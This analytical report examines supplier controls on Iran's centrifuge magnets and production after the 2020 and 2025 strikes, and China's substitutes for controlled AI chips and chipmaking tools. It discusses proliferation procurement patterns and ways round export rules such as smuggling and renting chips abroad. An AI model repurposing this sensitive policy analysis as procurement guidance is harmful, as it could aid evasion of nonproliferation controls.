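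A control list therefore has to describe what distinguishes a centrifuge magnet. The American export rules, in a copy on CustomsMobile, use the magnet's shape and magnetic properties. They also require either that the magnetic field line up very precisely with the ring or that the buyer specially request uniform material. This requirement probably best separates centrifuge magnets from others, since a loudspeaker can tolerate a slightly lopsided field much better than a fast rotor can. But it is hard to check at a border, because a precise magnet and an ordinary one can look the same.

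Strength is easier to measure, but any threshold for it is a compromise. *Ring Magnets* (Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis, 2013) explains that NSG members negotiate such thresholds to restrict sensitive technology without stopping normal commerce. The IR-1 is an old design that doesn't need an especially strong magnet, so a threshold low enough to cover its magnets would also cover many ordinary ones.

Below the threshold, the NSG relies on its catch-all rule, which works only if the seller or its government knows who the customer is. A company that sells magnets by the thousand to trading firms may not know, so control depends heavily on intelligence about buyers.

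### Seven rotors and tens of thousands of magnets

Iran at first told the IAEA that it had made all the components for its P-2 work in Iran. In spring 2004 it admitted that the contractor developing the machine had used magnets from Asian suppliers. The contractor had also asked a European intermediary about buying 4,000 more, which Iran said never arrived. The IAEA asked how an enquiry of that size fitted a small research project.

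The contractor had made only seven rotors. He acknowledged mentioning a possible order for many more than 4,000 magnets, but told the IAEA he had done so to attract the supplier and get a good price. Inspectors kept asking for details of the magnet purchases and were still waiting for them in August 2007.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) gave a fuller account that November. The contractor said he had acquired 150 P-2 magnets and tried to buy tens of thousands more, but the suppliers had cancelled the orders. After his contract ended in March 2003, he tried and failed to get more magnets for Iran's atomic energy organisation. The agency's own findings were consistent with the account of these later failures. The contractor had obtained his raw materials and minor items in Iran, except for bearings, oils and magnets.

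The contractor's 2004 explanation probably did not cover everything he had done, because a cancelled order is more than a bargaining ploy. Tens of thousands of magnets would be needed for a production plant, not for seven rotors, so the orders are better evidence of what Iran hoped to build than of what it could make. A contractor with a year or so to produce a test machine might well import magnets even if an Iranian factory could have learned to make them.

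The cancelled orders probably did not delay the P-2 work. Physics Today's *Iran attempted large-scale purchase of banned centrifuge magnets* (2013), a report on a later enquiry, implies a ratio of two magnets per centrifuge. At that rate, 150 magnets would have equipped about 75 machines, more than ten times as many as the contractor had rotors for. Iran did not begin installing IR-2ms, the later model based on the P-2, in its main plant until early 2013, so if the IR-2m uses similar magnets, Iran had about ten years to make them or find another seller. By August 2013 it had installed about 1,000 of the machines.

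The refusals could have caused a delay if they had persuaded Iran to stop the P-2 work in 2003, but Iran had stronger reasons to stop. Inspectors were uncovering its enrichment programme, and it agreed that autumn to suspend enrichment.

Iran needed far more magnets for its IR-1 centrifuges. At two per machine, the 18,000 centrifuges installed by the summer of 2013 would have required about 36,000 magnets, plus replacements for any that broke. Iran obtained enough, despite any trouble it had in finding them.

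### An enquiry for 100,000 magnets

In February 2013 the Institute for Science and International Security published screenshots of a request for 100,000 ring magnets that an Iranian trading company had posted on a Chinese commercial website, apparently in late 2011. Warrick (2013), in the Washington Post article *Iran’s Bid to Buy Banned Magnets Stokes Fears about Major Expansion*, reported that the magnets' dimensions appeared to match those of magnets in the IR-1, and that it was unclear whether the attempt to buy them had succeeded. The Institute, quoted in the Jerusalem Post, described a "large potential order" and inferred that Iran intended to greatly expand its number of IR-1s. According to Physics Today, 100,000 magnets would have been enough for up to 50,000 centrifuges, more than five times the number Iran then had.

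Some of the coverage went further than the evidence. AFP's *Iran sought nuclear parts in China* (2013) reported that Iran had "tried to smuggle" the magnets, and the Washington Post referred to purchase orders. Butt complained to the Post, and its ombudsman, Patrick Pexton, reviewed the material. Butt reproduces Pexton's reply in *What is the Quality of Scientific Evidence Against Iran?* (2014). Pexton thought the company was certainly looking for magnets, but the notes did not seem to him to support the phrase "place the order". He also found the date vague and was suspicious of such stories surfacing just before nuclear talks.

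Pexton was right to distinguish an enquiry from an order. Sending an enquiry through a website takes almost no effort, and a trader may ask for 100,000 units just to learn the price or get a seller's attention. Iran's P-2 contractor said he had exaggerated his likely orders for the same reason ten years earlier.

To assess whether the magnets were for centrifuges, Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis compared their strength with that of magnets Pakistan had tried and failed to buy in Germany in 1991 for its own P-2s. The Institute had published the strength of the magnets Iran sought but withheld their dimensions to avoid spreading sensitive information. The magnets were below the NSG's threshold, but Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis concluded that they were strong enough for an early machine such as the IR-1.

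Butt agrees with them about the magnets' strength. He told LobeLog that the magnets "could be consistent" with the IR-1's bearings, but objected that such magnets also suit many other products and that the evidence was very thin. The disagreement is therefore mostly about dimensions and precision. Only the Institute, its centrifuge expert and an unnamed European government had worked with the full specifications. They found that the magnets generally matched the IR-1's and would need only minor changes to the bearing.

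In 2012 Canada sanctioned the trading company that made the enquiry for supporting Iran's "proliferation sensitive" activities, although Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis note that it made no specific allegation public. The sanction and the reported match in dimensions make it more likely than not that the magnets were meant for centrifuges. The evidence that anyone ordered, paid for or received them is much weaker.

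It is also unclear which rule would have stopped the sale. Warrick reported that the magnets were on a UN list of goods Iran could not import, while Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis found them too weak to meet the NSG's threshold. Both could be right if the UN ban was broader or if the magnets met another test on the list. An ordinary magnet seller could hardly have worked out which rule applied from a web enquiry.

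The empty casings of early 2012 are some evidence of a real shortage, though they could have other explanations. Filling all 8,300 casings would have taken about 16,600 magnets, so if magnets were the missing part, Iran had an urgent reason to look for them abroad. By the summer of 2013, Iran had installed about as many IR-1s as the combined total of working machines and empty casings at its two largest plants in early 2012. Any magnet shortage that began around the time of the enquiry therefore lasted less than two years.

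Even a real shortage of magnets might not have reduced output, because by August 2013 Iran was leaving thousands of its installed IR-1 centrifuges idle. Magnets therefore delayed the programme by at most about two years in this period, and probably by close to zero.

The Institute was partly right about the expansion. Iran had installed thousands more IR-1s by the summer of 2013, but it never came close to adding another 50,000. The enquiry may have reflected the original plan for a plant of that size at Natanz, or a trader may simply have entered 100,000 in a web form because it was a round number.

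### What a large order can mean

Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2020), in *Illicit Trade Networks*, give several reasons why states buy such goods abroad. Some cannot make them reliably, and some lack the money to build whole industries. More industrialised states may want a foreign product to copy. Price matters too, especially for a part as common as a magnet. A factory that already supplies loudspeaker makers can probably produce 10,000 more rings for much less than a new workshop in Iran, even if the workshop's magnets would be good enough.

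A state may also buy far more than it needs because it expects controls to tighten. In 2011 the UN panel suspected that some of Iran's purchases might be for stock, and the reported enquiry would fit that suspicion. About 1,800 IR-1s may have failed each year at the main plant, and replacing both magnets in each would have taken 3,600 magnets a year. Iran was also adding about 450 new machines a month, which needed another 10,800 magnets a year. At that combined rate, 100,000 magnets would have lasted about seven years.

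The size of the enquiry therefore suggests a stockpile, a much larger plant or a trader's exaggeration. The programme may still have been unable to make magnets, since one that depended entirely on imports would have had the strongest reason to stockpile them. But the enquiry is weak evidence that workshops were idle for lack of magnets, because a buyer facing that problem would have needed a smaller batch quickly.

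A series of purchases would be much more informative than one large enquiry. If Iran's magnet purchases rose and fell with the number of centrifuges it installed, it probably depended on them. Purchases of magnetic material and equipment for magnetising it would suggest that Iran was making the rings at home but still needed foreign inputs. The best evidence of a shortage would be a stock of centrifuges complete except for their magnets.

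Such evidence has not become public. The public record consists mainly of the contractor's dealings in 2002 and 2003 and the web enquiry of about 2011. In the years between, Iran installed thousands of IR-1s, all of which needed magnets from somewhere. Failed purchases are more likely to become known than successful ones, because a supplier who refuses an order may report it, while a successful smuggler has a strong incentive to conceal the sale. A list of known refusals can therefore make a control look more effective than it was.

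Albright argues that states buy centrifuge parts abroad because they cannot make them. A foreign order for high-grade maraging steel is fairly good evidence that a state cannot make it, but an order for a magnet similar to those in ordinary loudspeakers is much weaker evidence.

### Iranian and Pakistani production

The best-known claim that Iran made its own magnets comes from the People's Mujahedeen of Iran, an armed opposition group, which announced that a factory west of Tehran had been making centrifuge parts, including magnets, for four and a half years. Foreign Minister Ali Akbar Salehi, quoted by DefenceTalk, confirmed that Iran made components there and denied that the factory was secret, but his quoted reply did not specify which components. The factory's existence is therefore well supported, but the claim that it made magnets rests on the opposition group's word.

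Even if the claim is true, it does not show that Iran is self-sufficient in ring magnets. The factory could have been finishing imported rings, or making too few for the enrichment plants. In 2021, analysts who thought most of Iran's old chokepoints had probably disappeared said it might still need some foreign magnets.

The public record does not establish whether or when Iran became self-sufficient in ring magnets. The 2015 nuclear deal did little to change this, because its special controls on rotor tubes and bellows gave outsiders no comparable count of magnets. By May 2025 Iran had about 22,000 centrifuges of all models installed. If each used two magnets, they contained about 44,000, and Iran could have made these, imported them or done both.

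Pakistan bought ring magnets from China in 1995, about ten years after it began mass-producing steel-rotor centrifuges. A mature programme was therefore still buying this part abroad, either because it had to or because it was easier.

The evidence on Pakistan's own magnet production is no better. Koch and Topping (1997), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program*, report that Pakistan had imported much of its centrifuge equipment and technology and that Khan's laboratory had "some ability" to make components, but they do not mention magnets. The failed purchase in Germany in 1991 and the Chinese sale four years later show that Pakistan was still looking for foreign magnets in the first half of the 1990s, but there is too little public evidence to tell when it stopped needing them.

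## Rebuilding Iran's centrifuge production after attacks

A state that can make its own centrifuge parts should be able to replace a destroyed workshop without foreign suppliers. Iran has had to attempt this twice. It lost its main assembly hall in July 2020, and by the end of 2022 it was installing several thousand advanced centrifuges a year. The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 did far more damage, and by December 2026 there was no public evidence that Iran was making centrifuges in large numbers again. Rebuilding would probably have taken at least this long even without supplier controls, so this is not yet evidence that the controls are working.

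### The assembly hall lost in 2020

The hall at Natanz could assemble several thousand advanced centrifuges a year. After losing the hall, Iran began building a replacement under a nearby mountain, and in April 2021 it opened a much smaller interim centre. In *Video Walk-Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center*, Albright and Burkhard (2022) estimated from an official Iranian video and recent installations that the interim centre could produce at most several hundred centrifuges a year.

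An Iranian law of December 2020 set a target of 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges by late 2021. Iran had installed only about 545 by late May 2022 and passed 1,000 between August and November, a little under a year late. Albright and Burkhard attribute the delay to the loss of the hall. Their argument is plausible but partly circular, because they inferred that the interim centre was small in part from the low number of installations.

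Iran may also have been short of parts. In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that is believed to have made rotor tubes or bellows. Iran moved this work to Isfahan, but the new workshop was still not operating on 24 January 2022 (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2022, *Where are Iran's new centrifuge manufacturing capabilities?*). Iran was also changing the design of the IR-6 and its troublesome bellows during these months.

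Production eventually recovered strongly. In November 2022 Iran had about 4,100 IR-2ms, IR-4s and IR-6s installed, and by May 2025 it had about 14,700 advanced centrifuges. The increase averaged about 350 a month, or 4,200 a year, roughly what the lost hall could have assembled. The replacement under the mountain was still unfinished, so Iran must have enlarged the interim centre, assembled machines somewhere else or drawn on a large hidden stock. Outsiders do not know which, because the inspectors' cameras are gone.

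Iran therefore took about 28 months, from July 2020 to November 2022, to go from losing the hall to expanding rapidly. Supplier controls may have lengthened this period through the shortage of maraging steel, but the destruction and the move from Karaj explain most of it. This was also a fairly easy test of home production, because workers at the hall had assembled and balanced parts from other workshops. Those workshops survived or moved, and Iran apparently kept most of their machine tools.

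### What the strikes of June 2025 destroyed

In June 2025 the attackers hit the workshops as well as the enrichment plants. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concluded that the strikes had destroyed or disabled almost 22,000 centrifuges. That is nearly every machine Iran had installed, so the figure is right only if hardly any survived in the buried halls, which no inspector has entered to check.

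The fullest public survey of the production chain is Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (November 2025), which uses satellite images taken up to five months after the strikes.

| Stage of production | Site | Condition in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor tubes and bellows | Isfahan, exact building unconfirmed | Above-ground site largely destroyed |
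| Non-rotating parts | Karaj | Destroyed, with no clean-up |
| Testing of new designs | Kalaye Electric, Tehran | Destroyed, with one narrow path cleared |
| Assembly | Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz | Tunnels nearly complete, not yet operating |
| Uranium hexafluoride | Isfahan conversion plant | Destroyed, with no rebuilding |
| Enrichment | Natanz and Fordow | Largely destroyed and inactive |

After 2020 Iran could still make centrifuge parts but had lost its assembly site. By late 2025 it had nearly finished a new hall designed to assemble several thousand centrifuges a year, but it had few if any known workshops to make the parts. Making parts had replaced assembly as the slowest step, and it depends much more on imported machinery and materials than assembly does.

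Iran showed some signs of recovery that winter. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2026) report in *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex* that from early December Iran repaired the frame of a wrecked building at Isfahan and put a new roof on it. They think the building probably made centrifuge parts, because it has an annex like one at Karaj and the Israeli military had linked that area to centrifuge manufacturing. The identification is reasonable but unconfirmed. Iran's purpose is also unclear, since it could have been recovering equipment, rebuilding a workshop or simply saving a sound structure.

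War then interrupted any rebuilding. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June but missed its 17 August deadline for a nuclear agreement. Tensions kept rising, and the two sides still had no settlement in early December, when Iran's foreign minister said the country was ready for either diplomacy or another war.

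The 2026 strikes seem to have destroyed few additional centrifuges. According to an Institute study reported by the Jerusalem Post, they did little new damage to enrichment plants that were already in ruins, because the attackers concentrated on sites connected with making the weapon itself. Most of the damage to centrifuge production therefore dates from June 2025.

### Estimates of the setback

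Official estimates of the setback in the weeks after the June 2025 strikes ranged from a few months to two years. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* and Al-Monitor (2025) reported the main ones. Independent analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security gave no figure but expected it to be long.

| Forecaster | Estimate | What it assumed |
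|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | "Maybe a few months" | Most centrifuges and the enriched uranium had survived |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | A few cascades running in "a matter of months" | Iran still had the necessary industrial capacity |
| US Department of Defense | One to two years | The main sites and important components were gone |
| Institute for Science and International Security | "A long time" before Iran neared its former capability | Iran had lost its centrifuges and its ability to make them |

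The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate is the weakest guide to the condition of the plants. Its analysts produced it very early and with low confidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. But President Trump's administration rejected the estimate, and it had an obvious interest in calling the operation a success. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the facilities had been "completely obliterated", according to the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Pentagon*. If that were literally true, one to two years would seem a short time to recover.

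Much of the disagreement comes from estimating the time to different milestones. Grossi was talking about a few cascades, and the Institute about a return to Iran's former capability. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that producing one weapon with surviving equipment would take less time than rebuilding the whole programme.

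The centrifuges Iran had installed in May 2025 had a combined capacity of about 57,000 SWU a year, based on the outputs given in earlier sections and 3.5 SWU a year for each IR-6. Replacing that capacity would take about 16,400 new IR-6s, but the 650 or so in the Institute's earlier calculation could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in about six weeks if Iran could still use its stock of highly enriched uranium.

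| Centrifuges made per year | Time to make 650 | Time to make 16,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 500, similar to the interim centre's estimated output | 1.3 years | 33 years |
| 4,200, the average rate of installation from late 2022 to May 2025 | 8 weeks | 3.9 years |

These times start only when the workshops are running again. Even so, Iran could be many years from regaining its old capacity but not much more than a year from a small plant. If enough usable machines survive, it would not need to make any for the small plant. Unnamed sources told the Jerusalem Post that a few hundred salvaged IR-6s could eventually produce enough material for a weapon. At the same output per machine, 300 IR-6s would take about three months to do this.

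Assessments from 2026 also differ mostly in emphasis. Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026) reports that in June David Albright said the centrifuge programme as it had been no longer existed, though "remnants" were left. *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026) reports that in August Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the New York Times that "the capability is largely still there". She was describing what Iran could still do with its uranium, equipment and knowledge, whereas Albright was describing an industry.

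Israeli experts have taken a middle position. Former security officials quoted in Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026) said in July that Iran still had advanced centrifuges and the expertise to rebuild. In *The threat from Isfahan*, Cohen (2026) reports that the nuclear analyst Ephraim Asculai called the delay significant in November but thought Iran had kept the resources it needed. None of these statements included a count of surviving machines.

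### How much of the delay comes from supplier controls

Suppose Iran would need D months to rebuild if it could buy whatever it wanted, and suppliers' refusals to sell add another C months. The record will only ever show the total, D + C.

That total was about 28 months after the much lighter damage of 2020. By December 2026, only about 18 months had passed since the strikes of June 2025. Even if Iran had made no centrifuges in that time, that would not show that supplier controls were holding it back.

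Iran also has reasons to wait besides supply problems. Israel or the United States could find and bomb a workshop, destroying scarce machine tools, and Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). In the late summer of 2025, Iran spread out at least 19 cooling units at Natanz, probably to protect them because they were hard to replace.

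For a small plant, C is probably close to zero, because Iran could use surviving centrifuges or assemble a few hundred from spare parts. It would not need to make more uranium hexafluoride either. When the bombing began, it had about nine tons of enriched uranium in that form, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent. Iran may have difficulty reaching this material, but export controls do not affect that.

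Controls matter more if Iran wants to make thousands of centrifuges a year again. It would have to equip several workshops at once, and its old conversion plant relied on a lot of imported equipment that is now under sanctions. Pakistan took anywhere from a year or two to five years to get around the refusal of a single item. Iran is more experienced than Pakistan was then, but it has more to replace. A reasonable guess is that controls would add one to two years to a full-scale recovery, though they could add nothing if the threat of war prevents rebuilding for that long anyway.

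### Machine tools, materials and skilled staff

Imported machine tools had made Iran's workshops less dependent on foreign parts, and losing many of those tools at once would make them more dependent again. Machine tools have therefore probably become the most useful item for suppliers to control, although nobody outside Iran knows how many survived. Iran's failure to clear the rubble at Karaj could mean that the tools there were beyond saving, or that it had removed them before the attack.

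Legal restrictions on Iran tightened just as its needs grew. In September 2025, the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal came back into force, along with a ban on enrichment. The United States already had a nearly complete embargo, so the change mainly affected exports from other countries. CSIS's *Preventing Iran’s Military Reconstitution* reports that the European Union and Japan tightened their own rules that month, with Japan extending its controls to machine tools wherever there was a risk of military use.

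The CSIS study covers only conventional weapons, but centrifuge workshops need some of the same kinds of machinery. CSIS expects China to be Iran's main supplier. Chinese tools are less accurate than the best European, Japanese and Taiwanese ones, but CSIS considers them largely adequate for Iran's military production. They may be less adequate for finely balanced rotors. Iran made thousands of rotors before the strikes, but the public record does not establish which machines it used.

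The better chokepoint may be the controller, the computer that guides an automated machine tool. CSIS estimates that the Japanese firm Fanuc supplies controllers for 50 to 60 per cent of such tools worldwide, and Germany's Siemens for another 20 to 25 per cent. Many Chinese tools also contain these controllers. Japanese and European export controls generally stop applying once a product reaches its first foreign buyer, whereas American controls still apply when it is resold. CSIS recommends requiring exporters to third countries to include a clause forbidding resale to Iran, as the European Union already does for some goods that might reach Russia.

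Rebuilding the missile and drone industries will compete with centrifuge production for whatever machinery and carbon fibre Iran can get. Iran may have enough fibre in stock for a few hundred new centrifuges. To make 16,400, it would need a steady supply of rotor-grade fibre and probably of high-grade steel. Controls on materials are therefore likely to matter later than controls on tools.

Export controls have much less effect on the supply of skilled people. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes an Institute assessment of May 2026, which found that the strikes had killed people central to Iran's nuclear work. It is unclear how many of them built centrifuges. A programme that was adding 350 machines a month must have trained many technicians, and Union Carbide's experience suggests that a small team can do a lot. A shortage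 of staff could slow a return to mass production but is unlikely to prevent a small restart.

### What inspectors can no longer count

Estimates of Iran's recovery depend on how many centrifuges it had made but not installed by June 2025. Inspectors had lost track of its rotors and bellows years earlier. Iran installed about 12,600 advanced centrifuges between November 2021 and May 2025. If its workshops made only 5 per cent more, it had about 630 spare machines, nearly enough to produce material for a bomb in six weeks.

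If Iran has no spare centrifuges, it would first have to restore its workshops, which could take a year or more. It could start enriching as soon as it had a place to install centrifuges if it has 630 intact spares and access to its enriched uranium. The same damage could therefore set Iran back by a few months or by several years. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, this uncertainty led the Institute, for the first time in over 15 years, to leave out its estimate of how quickly Iran could make weapon-grade uranium.

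Iran may already have a site for new centrifuges. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026 said the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels where Iran is thought to keep much of its highly enriched uranium.

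Satellite images can show a new roof or a truck at a tunnel entrance, but not whether a crate contains rotors. Counting the surviving rotors, bellows and machine tools would considerably narrow the range of estimates for how long rebuilding will take. By November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. It said that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026).

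## China's replacements for controlled AI chips and chipmaking tools

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Four years later China has replacements for every controlled input except the most advanced lithography machines, but they are weaker and scarcer than the originals. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will in 2026 produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia. About a third of the chips Huawei makes this year depend on foreign memory.

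### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip has a logic die, which is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and memory that feeds it data. Nvidia and Huawei design their chips but rely on foundries, mainly TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, to make them. A foundry uses a lithography machine to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that use it. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength, so a foundry has to expose the wafer several times to print comparable detail.

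Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic die and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Without enough bandwidth, the logic die sits idle until data arrives. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM.

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. One H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The measure excludes memory, networking and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, whose software is less mature than Nvidia's.

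### The rules in December 2026

| Input | American control |
|---|---|
| AI chips | Licence required above performance thresholds, first set in October 2022 |
| Chipmaking tools | Restricted since October 2022, including EUV machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | Restricted since December 2024 |
| Manufacture at foreign foundries | Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise |
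| Chips in data centres abroad | Since 19 November 2026, licence required if the data centre provides significant computing power to companies based in China |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls depend on an ability to detect diversion through third countries and to check who uses a chip after its sale, but do not provide that ability.

Chinese companies could not import the best Nvidia chips but could legally rent them in other countries. The rule in the last row of the table closes that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that it applies above a total of 12 million units of processing performance, counted across linked data centres. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days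 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned users.

Washington has also allowed some sales. In January 2026 it began case-by-case reviews of applications to export Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 but more memory. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the government approved sales to ten Chinese companies and imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

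By then China was blocking many of the chips itself. Beijing wants Chinese firms to depend less on American technology and had withheld approval for large-scale imports, leaving about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. Together, those H200s have about two thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

The licensing policy may not last. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and analysts quoted in *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift over China chip curbs* (2026) expect them to push for tighter controls. The White House, however, wants steady relations with Beijing.

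### Buying, smuggling and renting Nvidia chips

Chinese companies' quickest response was to keep using Nvidia chips, which involved no wait because some were already in the country. They had bought A100s, an earlier model, while it was legal, and they bought more chips whenever they expected a new restriction. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes this stockpiling, along with illegal purchases and rental through cloud companies. The Chinese firm Tencent said openly in 2024 that it had used A100s to develop an image model.

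Chinese developers also obtained newer chips, Nvidia's Blackwells, from smugglers and by renting them abroad, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that relays reporting by The Information. Blackwells are the usual choice for training the most advanced models. Renting became the more common method after an American crackdown on smuggling about a year ago. The AI company Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips by renting, and used rented chips in training its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026.

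China was already renting a great deal of foreign computing power by the time Washington acted. A South China Morning Post report, relayed in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), put China's remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's production for 2026 comes to about 880,000. The comparison is rough because the first figure is for capacity in use and the second is for a year's output, but rented foreign chips were clearly a major part of China's supply.

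The November rule makes the 2027 forecast doubtful. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule took effect more than four years after the first chip controls, so Chinese laboratories had time to train several generations of models on rented hardware.

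### Huawei's chips and SMIC's factories

Huawei had designed AI chips before October 2022, so its main obstacle was finding somewhere to make them. The Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown. Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of both in 2024 and 2025. It estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but that total is a poor guide to what China could make without foreign parts.

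SMIC was already producing a simple 7-nanometre chip by the summer of 2022, before the October controls. ("7-nanometre" is an industry label for a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.) In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a much more complex SMIC processor of the same class. AI chips are harder again because their dies are so large. A single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model,

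share of good dies = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D the average number of defects per square centimetre. The 910C uses two dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each. Suppose D is 0.25. Only 19 per cent of such dies would then be good, while for a die of 4 square centimetres the share would be 37 per cent.

Huawei's chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 4 square centimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose this design to get more working dies from SMIC, but the smaller dies reduced performance. On 8-bit arithmetic, the 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, compared with 0.76 for the earlier 910C, so Huawei's flagship became weaker on this measure as the company moved from Taiwanese to Chinese manufacturing. The 950 can also do 4-bit arithmetic at twice its 8-bit speed, which suits running models, but Nvidia's B300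 is nearly seven times faster at 4-bit work.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC's next process should improve density by only 20 per cent, and TSMC is advancing too. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

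SMIC was already years behind TSMC before October 2022, so that lag doesn't measure the delay the controls caused. The controls probably prevented SMIC from catching up by keeping EUV machines out of its factories, and they hurt Huawei more directly by cutting it off from TSMC.

### Memory

Memory has limited Huawei's output of AI chips more than logic has in 2026. Washington did not restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until December 2024, two years after the first chip controls. In the interval, Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. The delay helped Huawei through 2025, as the late control of inverters had helped Pakistan.

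Epoch AI modelled how Huawei would divide its production this year according to the memory it could get.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations, but the division between chips is uncertain.

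Huawei avoids the HBM shortage in half the chips by redesigning them. The 950PR uses a cheaper type of memory with 1.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, half that of the 910C. It is built for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Huawei keeps the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer word by word. The redesign made the 950PR more specialised but allowed Huawei to raise output quickly, with the chip in mass production in the first quarter of 2026.

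The first useful quantities of Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) arrived roughly a year and a half after the controls on it, but in 2026 there is enough for only 16 per cent of Huawei's chips. Chinese HBM is also about two generations behind the best. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses forecasts by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that this will rise to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

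More memory would not by itself bring Huawei level with Nvidia. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI splits the gap in total computing power into two factors:

2026: 73 times more usable memory × 2.7 times more computing power per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese factories are closing the first gap fast, but the second is growing over the same years because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

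### Lithography

China has made the least progress in EUV lithography. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year, with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. According to Reuters, the government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

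Generating the light is an achievement, but it is closer to spinning a first centrifuge than to running an enrichment plant. The machine also has to focus the light with extremely precise mirrors, align each layer of the circuit with the one below, and work quickly for months without stopping. Epoch AI still thought in its 2026 study that Chinese work on advanced lithography was unlikely to produce results until after 2030.

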